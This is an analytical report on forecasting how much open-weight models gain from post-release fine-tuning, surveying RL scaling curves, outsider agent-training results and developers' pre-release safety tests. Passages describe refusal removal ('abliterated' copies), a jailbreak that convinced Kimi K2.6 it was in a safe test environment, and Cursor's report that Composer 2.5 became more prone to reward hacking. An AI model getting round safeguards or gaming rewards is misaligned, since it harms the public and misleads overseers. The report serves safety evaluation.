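R(C) is the score after training with compute C, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the plateau the score approaches as C grows. The score has made half the gain from R₀ to A when C reaches m, and B sets how steeply it climbs.

In their largest test, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the unsettled first 1,500, and then continued the run to 100,000. The curve predicted a plateau of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted a plateau of 1.0 from the same data. Three repetitions of a smaller run gave plateaus within about 0.02 of each other.

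These forecasts are good, but they don't extrapolate far. In most of their tests, Khatri and colleagues forecast performance at double the compute, and in one they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The scores came from held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, mainly in mathematics. They leave agents to future work.

An invented example shows why distance matters so much. Let R₀ be 0.1 and B be 1, so that

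R(C) = 0.1 + (A − 0.1) / (1 + m/C).

Suppose one model has a plateau of 0.6 with m = 1,000, and another has a plateau of 0.9 with m = 1,660.

| GPU-hours | Plateau 0.6 | Plateau 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 500 | 26.7% | 28.5% |
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| 2,000 | 43.3% | 53.7% |
| 10,000 | 55.5% | 78.6% |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 GPU-hours could not tell these models apart, however many test tasks were available. At 10,000 GPU-hours one is a mediocre agent and the other a strong one. The reason is that when C is much smaller than m, the formula is approximately

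R(C) ≈ 0.1 + C × (A − 0.1)/m.

An early run gives only the ratio (A − 0.1)/m, which is about 0.0005 for both models, so it can't distinguish a low plateau reached soon from a high one reached later. Even 1,000 GPU-hours would not be enough to tell the two models apart with a 100-task test, because the test's score can easily be off by 9 points.

Cheng and colleagues got a similar result. They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of training, along with a simpler curve in which every doubling of computing adds the same number of points. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the computing. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simple curve and kept improving, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The quality of the early fit did not indicate which would happen. The forecasts were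 also less reliable for programming and planning, which agents depend on heavily, than for mathematics.

### What the forecast costs, and whose training it predicts

The short runs in this research are large by an evaluator's standards. The first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run by Khatri's team would cost $125,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, a rate that is probably too low for the newer chips they used. If evaluators trust the method only to forecast results at twice the compute of the short run, they would have to spend $500,000 to forecast the result of a million-dollar attack.

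The curve also describes only one training recipe. Khatri and colleagues found that different recipes level off at different heights, and that a recipe that leads early can fall behind later. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last step of the model's calculation raised the plateau from 0.52 to 0.61. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which no one could have predicted from a curve fitted to its stable early phase. If an evaluator extends a curve from a mediocre recipe, a more skilful attacker could exceed the forecast.

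The most relevant back-test for agents is Apple's *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 849 models of four sizes on demonstrations of tool use in artificial apps, such as shops and calendars. They fitted a formula to the runs that used less computing and predicted the scores of the quarter that used the most, which included runs with 16 times as much computing as any in the fit. The average error was 0.0285 on a normalised score from benchmarks with tools the models had not trained on, compared with 0.1706 for a formula based only on the number of training tasks.

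As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and new starting data helped more than adding tasks for the same tools. An evaluator who trains in a handful of environments and extrapolates the curve would therefore underestimate an attacker who has hundreds. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that, in reinforcement learning, additional environments helped more than additional attempts in all 21 settings it examined. But the fitted numbers changed between settings, so an evaluator can apply the general lesson but would still have to measure the curve for each new model.

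Apple's result is a limited guide to the worst case. The models learned by imitating a stronger open model, GLM-5.2, and only on tasks that GLM-5.2 had solved within four attempts. Szot and colleagues chose imitation because reinforcement learning in every setting would have cost too much. Their formula predicts how well a model copies this teacher, but it is little help in predicting how much the model could improve by practising on its own. The forecast also used hundreds of training runs, which few evaluators could repeat for each release.

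Reinforcement learning may not follow a smooth curve in a new environment. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) examined Craftax, a game in which an agent explores and gathers resources. The fitted formulas were accurate, but the best achievable performance did not follow a single simple law throughout training, and the paper argues against expecting such laws for arbitrary environments. The agents were not language models, so these results are a reason to be cautious about forecasting the performance of language-model agents, but they don't show that it can't be done.

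### Learning from other models' results

The cheapest forecasts involve no training and hardly any testing. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, looked for ordinary test questions that predict agent scores. From 19 benchmarks of skills such as planning, programming and following instructions, they picked about 100 questions whose results best tracked performance on an agent benchmark. They then fitted a weighted sum,

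predicted agent score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀,

where each x is the model's result on one question and each w is a weight learned from other models.

The method was tested on 14 models by predicting each one's score with weights fitted to the other 13. The average error was under 4 percentage points on four agent benchmarks, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. It cost less than 1% as much as running the agents. A full run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600, based on the study's estimate of $1.19 per task.

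PACE predicts how a model performs as an agent now, but the evaluator wants to know how it would perform after more training. PACE might still help with a model that its developer has kept tool-like. If the 14 models have all had some agent training, the prediction for a tool-like model would be roughly the score that models with its knowledge and skill normally get. If PACE predicted 50% and the model scored 5%, the evaluator would have strong reason to suspect a large fine-tuning gap. Nobody has tested PACE in this way, and a weighted sum learned from 13 models could be badly wrong for a model unlike any of them.

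Other forecasters combine many benchmark results into a single capability index, then predict a model's agent score from the scores of models with a similar index. This is reasonable for the average model, but it will mispredict models whose agent performance is unusually high or low for their general ability, like the six with similar MMLU scores and a 30-point spread on SWE-bench.

The four models that Qin and colleagues fine-tuned show what goes wrong when the training behind the forecast is too light. A straight line through their results gives

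tuned score ≈ 13.8 + 0.64 × base score,

with both scores in percentage points and one attempt per task. For MiMo, whose base score was 37.7%, the line predicts 38%. That could be an accurate forecast of what the same 70,000 examples would do for MiMo. After its developer's own post-training, MiMo scored 74%. Any regression of this kind inherits the budget and skill of whoever trained the models in it, so an evaluator worried about a seven-figure attacker needs results from models that somebody trained at that scale.

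In 2024, Snell and colleagues studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models become large enough. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump appear in smaller models, and they used fine-tuned small models to predict when larger ones would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. They tested this on standard question-and-answer benchmarks from before agents were common. An evaluator of open weights instead has a fixed model size and an unknown amount of later training. Still, the finding is another reason not to assume that a model scoring near zero is far from acquiring an ability.

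### Back-testing on an earlier model

None of these studies takes a general model that fails as an agent, predicts its score after large-scale agentic reinforcement learning, and then runs that training to check the prediction. To skip a full test, a developer would need this kind of forecast.

A company can test its forecasting method without a new large run by using an earlier model's checkpoint from before its agentic training. It could give the checkpoint to a team that doesn't know how the trained model performed and ask them to forecast its performance from probes and a short run. Comparing the forecast with the known result would show how far off the method was. Repeating this with three or four earlier models would give a rough margin of error. If the forecasts had been as much as 20 points too low, the company would have to allow for a result of 55% when the forecast for its new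 model was 35%.

Until such checks exist, forecasts are more useful for deciding where to spend money than for justifying not spending it. If a $600 probe or a few hundred GPU-hours of training suggests a strong agent, the evaluator has good reason to pay for a longer run. A low forecast is a much weaker reason to stop, particularly if the score was still rising when the short run ended or the model did well on the component skills.

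## Gains that outsiders obtained after release

Since 2025, companies and research groups have taken open models that others released and trained them into better agents. Most chose software repair, where automatic tests make the reward easy to check. Each result is a lower bound on what a later modifier could do with those weights, but it isn't a proper back-test because the original developers don't seem to have published forecasts to compare it with.

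### Five measured gaps

The cheapest of the five training runs started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Skywork-SWE*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on 8,209 records of agents successfully repairing real programs. The fine-tuning took 12 hours on eight H800 chips, not counting the work of producing the records with stronger models. The score was still rising with the amount of data when the team ran out of records.

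Other teams improved models without a stronger teacher. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the cloud company Nebius trained Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. As released, the model often failed because it wrote commands the scaffold couldn't read or sent two at once. The team ran it ten times on each of 7,249 practice tasks and trained it on the 6,548 successful attempts, leaving out the steps with format errors. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 35.7%, and a second round with longer attempts raised it to 39.0%.

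Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) started from Qwen3-32B and used only reinforcement learning, on about 4,500 tasks. The run took six days on 64 H100s.

Cursor, which sells a programming tool, made the largest effort. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base model, and Moonshot confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in environments that copy its own product. It later trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi checkpoint.

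The first three rows below give scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the last two on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes through a command line. All scores are percentages for a single attempt.

| Source | Base model | Shipped | Tuned | Gap (points) | Same scaffold? | Stated compute | Months since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 6.4 | 38.0 | 31.6 | Probably | 96 H800-hours, without the data | 7 |
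| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4 | 39.0 | 27.6 | Yes | 128 H200s, duration not given | 11 |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23.0 | 42.2 | 19.2 | Yes | 9,216 H100-hours | 2 |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 | Yes | About 3 times the base model's | 2 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 22.0 | Cursor's, perhaps a later version | About 6 times the base model's | 4 |

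The shipped score in the first row comes from a comparison that Golubev's team compiled. The compute multiples in the last two rows come from Cursor's statements about its own compute use. The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president saying that the base model accounts for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. For Composer 2.5, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor's own training used 85% of the total compute.

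At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the DeepSWE run would cost about $23,000 and the Skywork fine-tuning $240. The three Qwen models, which are the closest in this group to a model whose developer says it isn't an agent, gained 19 to 32 points. Kimi K2.5 was already a capable agent, and Cursor used several times the model's original training compute to add 14 to 22 points. The benchmarks differ, so these gains can't be compared exactly. Still, the smaller gain for Kimi K2.5 is consistent with the small gain from hacking practice on gpt-oss, which was also already an agent.

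Some published gains are small. In the comparison by Golubev's team, SkyRL-Agent-14B-v0 scored 21.6%, compared with 18.0% for its base model, Qwen3-14B.

### One model, several shipped scores

A gap also depends on the model's score before fine-tuning, and teams that test the same weights often report different scores. Golubev's comparison lists Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct at 6.4%, 7.0% and 14.3% before training, depending on which team measured it. Using 14.3% instead of 6.4% as the starting score would shrink Skywork's gap from 31.6 points to 23.7.

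The starting scores for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct differ even more. Nebius measured 11.4%, but another team in the same comparison started from 25.4%. If that team's setup was better suited to the model before fine-tuning, about half of Nebius's 27.6-point gain was available without changing the weights.

gpt-oss-120b shows how far this can go. OpenAI reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Golubev's team measured 22.8% in its own scaffold, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists 26.0% in another. An outsider could train the model from 22.8% to 50%, announce a gain of 27 points, and still have an agent that does worse than the one OpenAI says it released.

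Cursor reports two scores for Kimi K2.5 on public benchmarks, one from its own scaffold and one published by Moonshot. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7%. That is 8.6 points above Kimi's score in Cursor's scaffold but only 0.7 above Moonshot's figure, and Cursor calls the two models similar on this test. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 leads by 14.4 points using Cursor's score for Kimi and by 10.9 using Moonshot's. The biggest gap, 25.3 points, is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. That benchmark closely resembles the training environments.

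For a release decision, the fair baseline is the best score anyone can get from the model before fine-tuning. Most of these teams used the base model's score in their own scaffold, so their reported gains probably overstate what training alone added. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the tuned scores, such as the 39% of programs that one agent repaired.

### What the published cases leave out

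Teams publish successes much more readily than failures, which matters more for estimating an attacker's chances than for estimating a capability ceiling. One genuine success raises the lower bound on the ceiling no matter how many other teams failed. But nobody can work out from five successes alone how often a team with $23,000 would get a 19-point gain.

Together AI describes the approaches that failed or helped little. It started reinforcement learning from four versions of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on demonstrations from Claude models, and none improved after 100 rounds. Two other sets of practice tasks gave limited gains, often because the model failed every attempt at a task. Training without the model's reasoning mode also achieved little. An evaluator who had made one of those choices and stopped would have reported a small fine-tuning gap for Qwen3-32B.

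Some successes also stay hidden. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, a developer found the name in an identifier that Cursor's servers returned, and a co-founder then called the omission "a miss". Other companies may be selling heavily retrained open models that nobody has traced.

Contamination is harder to correct for. SWE-bench Verified consists of old, public repairs, and Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that leading models could reproduce some solutions from memory. Removing the benchmark's repositories from the fine-tuning data, as the Skywork and DeepSWE teams did, doesn't erase what the base model has already memorised, so agent training could raise the score partly by helping the model use remembered answers.

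Nebius has the best evidence on whether such gains are real, because it also tested its agent on tasks collected in May and June 2025, months after Alibaba released the base model. The agent gained 20.5 points on the May tasks and 17.1 on the June tasks, compared with 27.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the improvement was real. Judging by the scores, each month had only about 40 tasks, too few to show how much of the difference was due to contamination.

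Other teams could follow the design of *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter model several times on each dataset and averaged the results over three runs. It excluded two benchmark tasks that an empty answer would pass, kept the tasks used for choosing a checkpoint separate from the rest, and added a second benchmark. Each run took 168 to 401 GPU-hours and cost roughly $400 to $1,000.

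The skill gained from fine-tuning may also be narrow. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning on 128 A100 chips for six to eight days. The resulting software-repair agents completed only about 5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Someone who wanted a general agent from that model would have needed to train it on much more varied tasks.

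None of the five teams was trying to build a harmful agent, so their results are not direct evidence about intrusion or weapons. Persistence and recovery from errors are also useful to an intruder, but no team measured whether training had made the models better at hacking. Commercial training can also introduce faults. Cursor warned that training on synthetic tasks had made Composer 2.5 more prone to reward hacking than its predecessor.

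### Measuring gains in equivalent training compute

Before these agents existed, researchers had tried to estimate how much people could improve a finished model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a study with contributors from the research institute Epoch AI, reviewed published improvements of five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better data. The improvements affected different tasks, so the team converted them into a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. If P(C) is the performance of an ordinary model trained with compute C, and an enhancement lifts a model trained with C₀ to performance P*, the gain is the number g for which

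P(g × C₀) = P*.

A gain of 5 means that the developer would have needed five times as much training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Most of the techniques in the review gave gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The team relied on other people's results and did no experiments of its own.

METR studied a related quantity, the elicitation gap, which is the difference between a model's performance in a test and what better elicitation could get from it. In early work published in 2024, METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had improved it as an agent more than METR's own changes to its tools and prompts had. This suggested that evaluators who don't train a model further can miss the larger share of the gap.

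The 2025 cases fit the estimate of how much compute fine-tuning takes. DeepSWE used 9,216 GPU-hours, less than half a percent of the 2.1 million that OpenAI reports for training gpt-oss-120b, which may have taken a similar amount of compute to DeepSWE's base model. Composer 2 doesn't fit the estimate, since Cursor used around three times the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning typically takes little compute, but a rich company can continue long after further gains start to require much more.

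The newer gains are harder to convert into equivalent training compute. In Nebius's scaffold, the tuned Qwen2.5-72B scored about the same as an untuned DeepSeek-V3-0324 (39.6%) and well above Alibaba's newer and larger Qwen3-235B in its non-reasoning mode (25.8%). So agent training can make up for a generation of progress on this task. These scores don't give a compute multiple, because the models also differ in data and methods. Compute-equivalent gain may not even be a suitable measure in these cases. When a model fails because it can't format a command, more ordinary pretraining might never fix the problem, and the calculated gain would be enormous without meaning much.

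### Would a test at release have found these gains?

An evaluator with the Princeton team's budget of 8 GPU-hours could not have reproduced any of these gains. DeepSWE's run used more than 1,100 times that budget. Skywork's run used only 12 times the budget, but it depended on demonstrations from stronger models, which the Princeton threat model rules out.

Even on a small budget, testers could have retried a small sample of tasks and found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was capable of much more than its first attempts suggested. As released, the model solved 11.4% of the benchmark tasks in one attempt and 31.0% in at least one of ten. The 31.0% was still too low as a forecast of the tuned score, since after training the model solved 39.0% in one attempt and 58.4% in at least one of ten. Cursor likewise reports that reinforcement learning raised both Composer's average score and its best score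 over several attempts.

OpenAI's assumed budget starts at about 400,000 GPU-hours, which is 43 times what DeepSWE used and enough to run Nebius's 128 chips for more than four months. Compute would probably not have been the obstacle for the three Qwen models. The evaluator would also have needed the right tasks and methods, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, and the practice tasks and DAPO algorithm that Nebius used to train it both appeared in 2025. An evaluator with a million dollars could have built substitutes, but Nebius's results don't show whether they would have worked as well.

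Qwen3-32B is a more favourable case, because the tasks that worked for DeepSWE were available by the time Alibaba released the model in April 2025, but the evaluator would still have had to choose them over the two other public sets that worked poorly. A run on Qwen3-32B designed like OpenAI's cybersecurity run might well have missed most of the gain, whatever its budget.

The type of training also matters. In tests on a smaller Qwen model, Cursor found that more continued pretraining on code improved the results of the same reinforcement learning afterwards. Neither OpenAI's test nor Princeton's included continued pretraining, so an evaluator who copied their methods would leave out one of the things that improved Composer 2.

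Composer 2 probably cost more than a seven-figure budget would cover. Cursor hasn't stated its compute in GPU-hours, but a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, Cursor's share, at three times that compute, would be about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or $15 million at the prices and chip speeds assumed for the legal thresholds. The token count is only illustrative, and Cursor's newer chips would change the price. Whatever the total, Cursor's share was about nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models.

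Moonshot could reasonably say that it didn't need to test for an attacker with a fine-tuning budget as large as Cursor's. Cursor could probably have trained a similar model itself, and it is now training a larger one from scratch with SpaceX. Cursor also sells access to Composer without releasing the weights, so attackers don't get the improved weights.

Even a good test at release would have become outdated. DeepSWE raised Qwen3-32B's score to 42.2% in July 2025, and by early 2026 other teams had achieved higher scores with the same model. *SWE-TRACE* lists an agent at 52.6% that used only supervised fine-tuning, and *SWE-Master* (2026) lists one at 54.6%. *SWE-Master* also includes an agent built on the base version of Qwen2.5-72B that reached 58.5%, nearly 20 points above what Nebius achieved with the chat version. The scaffolds differ, so training may not account for all of these increases.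 But an estimate that matched the best result of mid-2025 would have been more than 10 points too low within a year.

Fine-tuning also became cheaper. In *SERA*, an Allen Institute for AI project, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) estimate that their method matches an earlier reinforcement-learning agent at one twenty-sixth of the cost. To produce training data, they had a stronger teacher model make changes to real programs, and checked its records by comparing the text of two attempts instead of running tests. An agent trained this way for about $2,000, including the data, outperformed earlier agents whose data and code were fully public. For $1,300, they could specialise a model in a single codebase and match or exceed its teacher on that code. They present this as a benefit for companies with private code, but an attacker could use the same method to study one widely used program.

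The choice of fine-tuning recipe can matter more than anything else. Qin and colleagues' light fine-tuning brought Qwen3-30B to 19.6% on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-TRACE* reports 63.5% for an agent built on Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained on demonstrations, then with reinforcement learning that gave feedback on intermediate steps. The two teams used different scaffolds and may have started from different versions of the model, so the 44-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the recipe. Still, a developer who had run only the lighter recipe could have published a tuned score less than a third as high as the one outsiders later reported.

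## What published tests of open models include

To test gpt-oss before releasing it, OpenAI trained it for dangerous capability, and it published the results. The release documents of two more recent open models describe lighter tests. One developer removed its model's refusals, and the other reports results only for the model as released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI and its regulation in several countries, found large differences in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standards.

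OpenAI writes in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. These tests can be compared against that standard.

### Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Willison notes that the company admits Inkling is not the strongest model available and offers it mainly as a base for customisation, including on Tinker, its own fine-tuning service. Because the weights are meant to be fine-tuned, the released model's score is an especially poor guide to the capability of the versions people will run.

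Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a post published 16 days after Inkling's release, describes an assessment made up of internal tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to elicit worst-case capabilities.

The internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and hacking. They measured what the model knows about these subjects and whether it can apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Other tests covered direct requests for harmful content, misuse of the model as an agent with tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The company reports that both models performed similarly to other open-weight models.

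The outside organisations each took a different subject:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about self-harm and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being under evaluation |

All four had early access to Inkling, which could mean access to the weights or only to an interface. The difference matters most for FAR.AI's work, because a tester with only an ordinary interface can look for prompts that get past the model's refusals but can't train the model to stop refusing.

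The fine-tuning study comes closest to a test under an attacker budget. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes "refusal-suppressed variants" of the model, which comply with requests that the released model would refuse. The company used them to estimate the model's capability in weapons and hacking without safeguards. The card doesn't mention further training to improve the variants' skills, such as OpenAI gave gpt-oss, and it doesn't report a training budget or the variants' scores.

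The term "worst-case" therefore overstates what the study covered, at least as the card describes it. Judging by gpt-oss, removing refusals may show much of what an attacker could gain in biology, but it shows much less about how much an agent could improve with practice.

The card covers agentic capability under loss of control, alongside deception and sabotage. The company compared Inkling with leading public models and found it "materially below frontier capabilities". The card mentions refusal-suppressed variants only for weapons and hacking, so the agentic finding seems to apply to the shipped model.

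Even so, other published scores support the company's main conclusion that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. In the card's comparison, Inkling scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%, so anyone who wanted a capable agent in July 2026 could have downloaded a better one. Cursor's training of Kimi K2.5 added 22 points on a version of the same benchmark. A similar effort might bring Inkling past the untuned GLM-5.2, but an attacker could put that effort into GLM-5.2 instead.

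The comparison would mislead if Inkling responded to fine-tuning much better than its rivals do. This is a real possibility because Inkling was designed as a base for customisation. The company writes that it considered whether Inkling's "capacity for customization" could make harmful capability easier to use, but the card doesn't report how Inkling's response to fine-tuning compares with its rivals'. The company runs a fine-tuning service, so it is well placed to measure this by giving Inkling and a rival the same training and comparing their gains.

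Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists, among its open questions for applicants, how to estimate the loss of safeguards as a function of an attacker's time, data or optimisation effort. An answer would be a curve like the one evaluators can draw by scoring saved checkpoints, and testing a single refusal-suppressed variant gives at most one point on it.

Almost all the safety numbers in the card are about refusals. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, and 78.0% on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial requests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. These scores are useful to a business that plans to run the model unmodified, but someone who downloads the model can remove its tendency to refuse. They would keep any dangerous capabilities, and the card gives only a conclusion about those.

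The company found that Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were indirect or framed as role-play. To address this remaining risk, it recommends that people who deploy the model filter its inputs and outputs. This remedy has the same limit, because an attacker won't add the filters, though honest businesses may.

### Smaller versions of a tested model

Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same kinds of test as the card for the larger model, Inkling, and reaches the same conclusion. Assessing the smaller model separately was right because it scored higher than Inkling on both SWE-bench Verified (80.2% against 77.6%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (64.7% against 63.8%), and it is easier to run. In compressed form it requires 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Inkling requires 600.

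A test of the largest model in a family may not cover the smaller ones. OpenAI chose gpt-oss-120b for its adversarial fine-tuning and released gpt-oss-20b at the same time. The smaller model scored 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified, within two points of the larger one, and can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger model is better for estimating the most an attacker could achieve with a large budget, but the smaller one may be more useful to an attacker with a few hundred dollars, because each dollar pays for more training.

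### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters, in August 2026. It designed the model for agentic work on consumer hardware and distilled it from a larger model, Muse Spark, by training it to imitate that model. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reproduces Meta's model card on its page *Muse Glimmer 30B*. The card reports a score of 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified and advertises the model's ability to diagnose a failed tool call and try again.

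Meta did not consider Muse Glimmer advanced enough to fall under its framework for frontier AI, but assessed it anyway "as a matter of prudence". It rated the risks in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of control as moderate or lower. Only the chemistry and biology rating is based on tests of Muse Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two from Muse Spark, a broadly stronger model that had received the same ratings.

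The inference would be sound if people could use Muse Glimmer only as shipped. In terms of the shipped score S and the capability ceiling C at budget b, Meta has evidence that

S(Glimmer) ≤ S(Spark).

It would need

C(Glimmer, b) ≤ S(Spark),

and the first inequality doesn't imply the second. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes a section on how the company secures that model's weights, so its rating is for a model that outsiders can't freely retrain. Muse Glimmer's weights are public, and Meta's card describes the full-precision copy as suitable for fine-tuning.

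Muse Glimmer is about the size that outsiders find most convenient to train. Together AI spent roughly $23,000 on compute to train Qwen3-32B and raised its score by 19 points. Muse Glimmer starts as a much better agent than Qwen3-32B did, so the same method would probably add less. But agentic training should matter most for hacking and loss of control, the two areas where Meta drew its conclusions by inference.

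The evidence on chemistry and biology is better. Meta reported scores on six tests for Muse Glimmer, two open models of similar size, and the much stronger Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six, by margins of 1.7 points on ProtocolQA to 17.4 on one biology test. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored higher than Muse Glimmer on four of the six. Gemma is the more relevant comparison for someone with a single graphics card, and that comparison supports Meta's view that the release was unlikely to enable new threats.

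Fine-tuning Muse Glimmer could reverse the smallest of these margins, though an attacker could also fine-tune the competing models. The scores are better evidence of what Muse Glimmer's release added than of how capable it could become.

Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its testing of Code World Model, an earlier open model, on the stated assumption that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most malicious users, but a non-expert can download a copy that someone else has modified. Fine-tuning also requires less skill than it used to. The page that reproduces Muse Glimmer's card includes a few lines of code for loading the model into fine-tuning software. That step no longer takes an expert, although training a good agent is much harder.

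### Tests by outsiders

Outsiders can test an open model without asking the developer, but many change only the prompt. CBS News reports on a test of Kimi K2.6 by Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems. A researcher interfered with the model's system instructions, the standing text that governs its replies, and got it to respond as though it were running in a safe test environment. The model then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. It also wrote a jailbreak for a second assistant, whose answers were less restricted and more detailed. The process took a week. Mindgard told Moonshot, the developer, and had not heard back when the article appeared.

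The test shows that Kimi K2.6's safeguards can fail without any change to its weights. However, it measured only whether the model would comply, and the article doesn't mention anyone checking whether the instructions would work. Mindgard's researcher suggested that a jailbroken agent could in theory create a swarm of other agents that improve themselves. The test offers little support for this idea, because writing an unrestricted prompt for another assistant is much easier than creating such a swarm.

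A week of prompting was also more work than an attacker needs to do. Mindgard's founder told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and a search for that word on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. An evaluator interested in capability could start with one of those copies and spend the week on training.

Tests run through a hosted interface don't measure the fine-tuning gap. They can also underestimate the shipped model's capability if the hosting company adds filters or length limits, which don't apply to someone running the weights on their own hardware. Evaluators can avoid that problem by running the unmodified weights on their own machines, but this still gives them only the shipped model's score.

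*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a set of testing software published by FAR.AI, measures the safety gap, which is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The researchers removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and tested them on chemistry, biology and hacking. Removing the safeguards substantially increased effective dangerous capability, and the gap was wider for larger models. A developer who leaves refusals in place during testing is therefore likely to understate the danger most for its largest model. The safety gap is only part of the fine-tuning gap, because removing safeguards doesn't teach a model anything new.

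Google's Gemma 4 gives another reason to test more than the chat version. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists both pretrained and instruction-tuned weights, so an attacker who wants to avoid the chat model's trained habits can start from the pretrained weights. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, noted that the family's general benchmark figures came from Google's own report and that nobody had independently replicated them at the time. Meta's biology scores for Gemma 4 31B are a partial check from a competitor, though again with no described change to the weights.

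The table compares the main tests.

| Model | Tester | Change to the weights | Areas measured | Published budget | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Refusals removed, then training for skill | Biology, hacking | Seven figures assumed; actual compute for hacking not given | METR and others reviewed the method; SecureBio ran tests |
| Inkling and Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | Refusals removed | Weapons, hacking | None in the model cards | Four organisations tested Inkling |
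| Muse Glimmer | Meta | None described in the card | Chemistry, biology | None in the card | None named in the card |
| Kimi K3, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B | Meta | None described | Chemistry, biology | None | Meta is itself an outsider |
| Kimi K2.6 | Mindgard | None | Willingness to answer harmful requests | One week of work | Mindgard is itself an outsider |

Only the first row includes training for skill, and that training did not extend to general agentic ability.

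### Tests not done and tests not published

If a model card doesn't mention a test, the developer may still have run it. The Muse Glimmer card, for example, doesn't mention removing refusals. Meta may not have done this, or may have described it elsewhere, since the card refers readers to a fuller report and to the Muse Spark report for its methods. In an account of its safety testing, Meta reports that it evaluated Muse Spark before and after adding protections, so it could easily have tested an unprotected Muse Glimmer too. For Code World Model, by contrast, Meta stated that it left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment.

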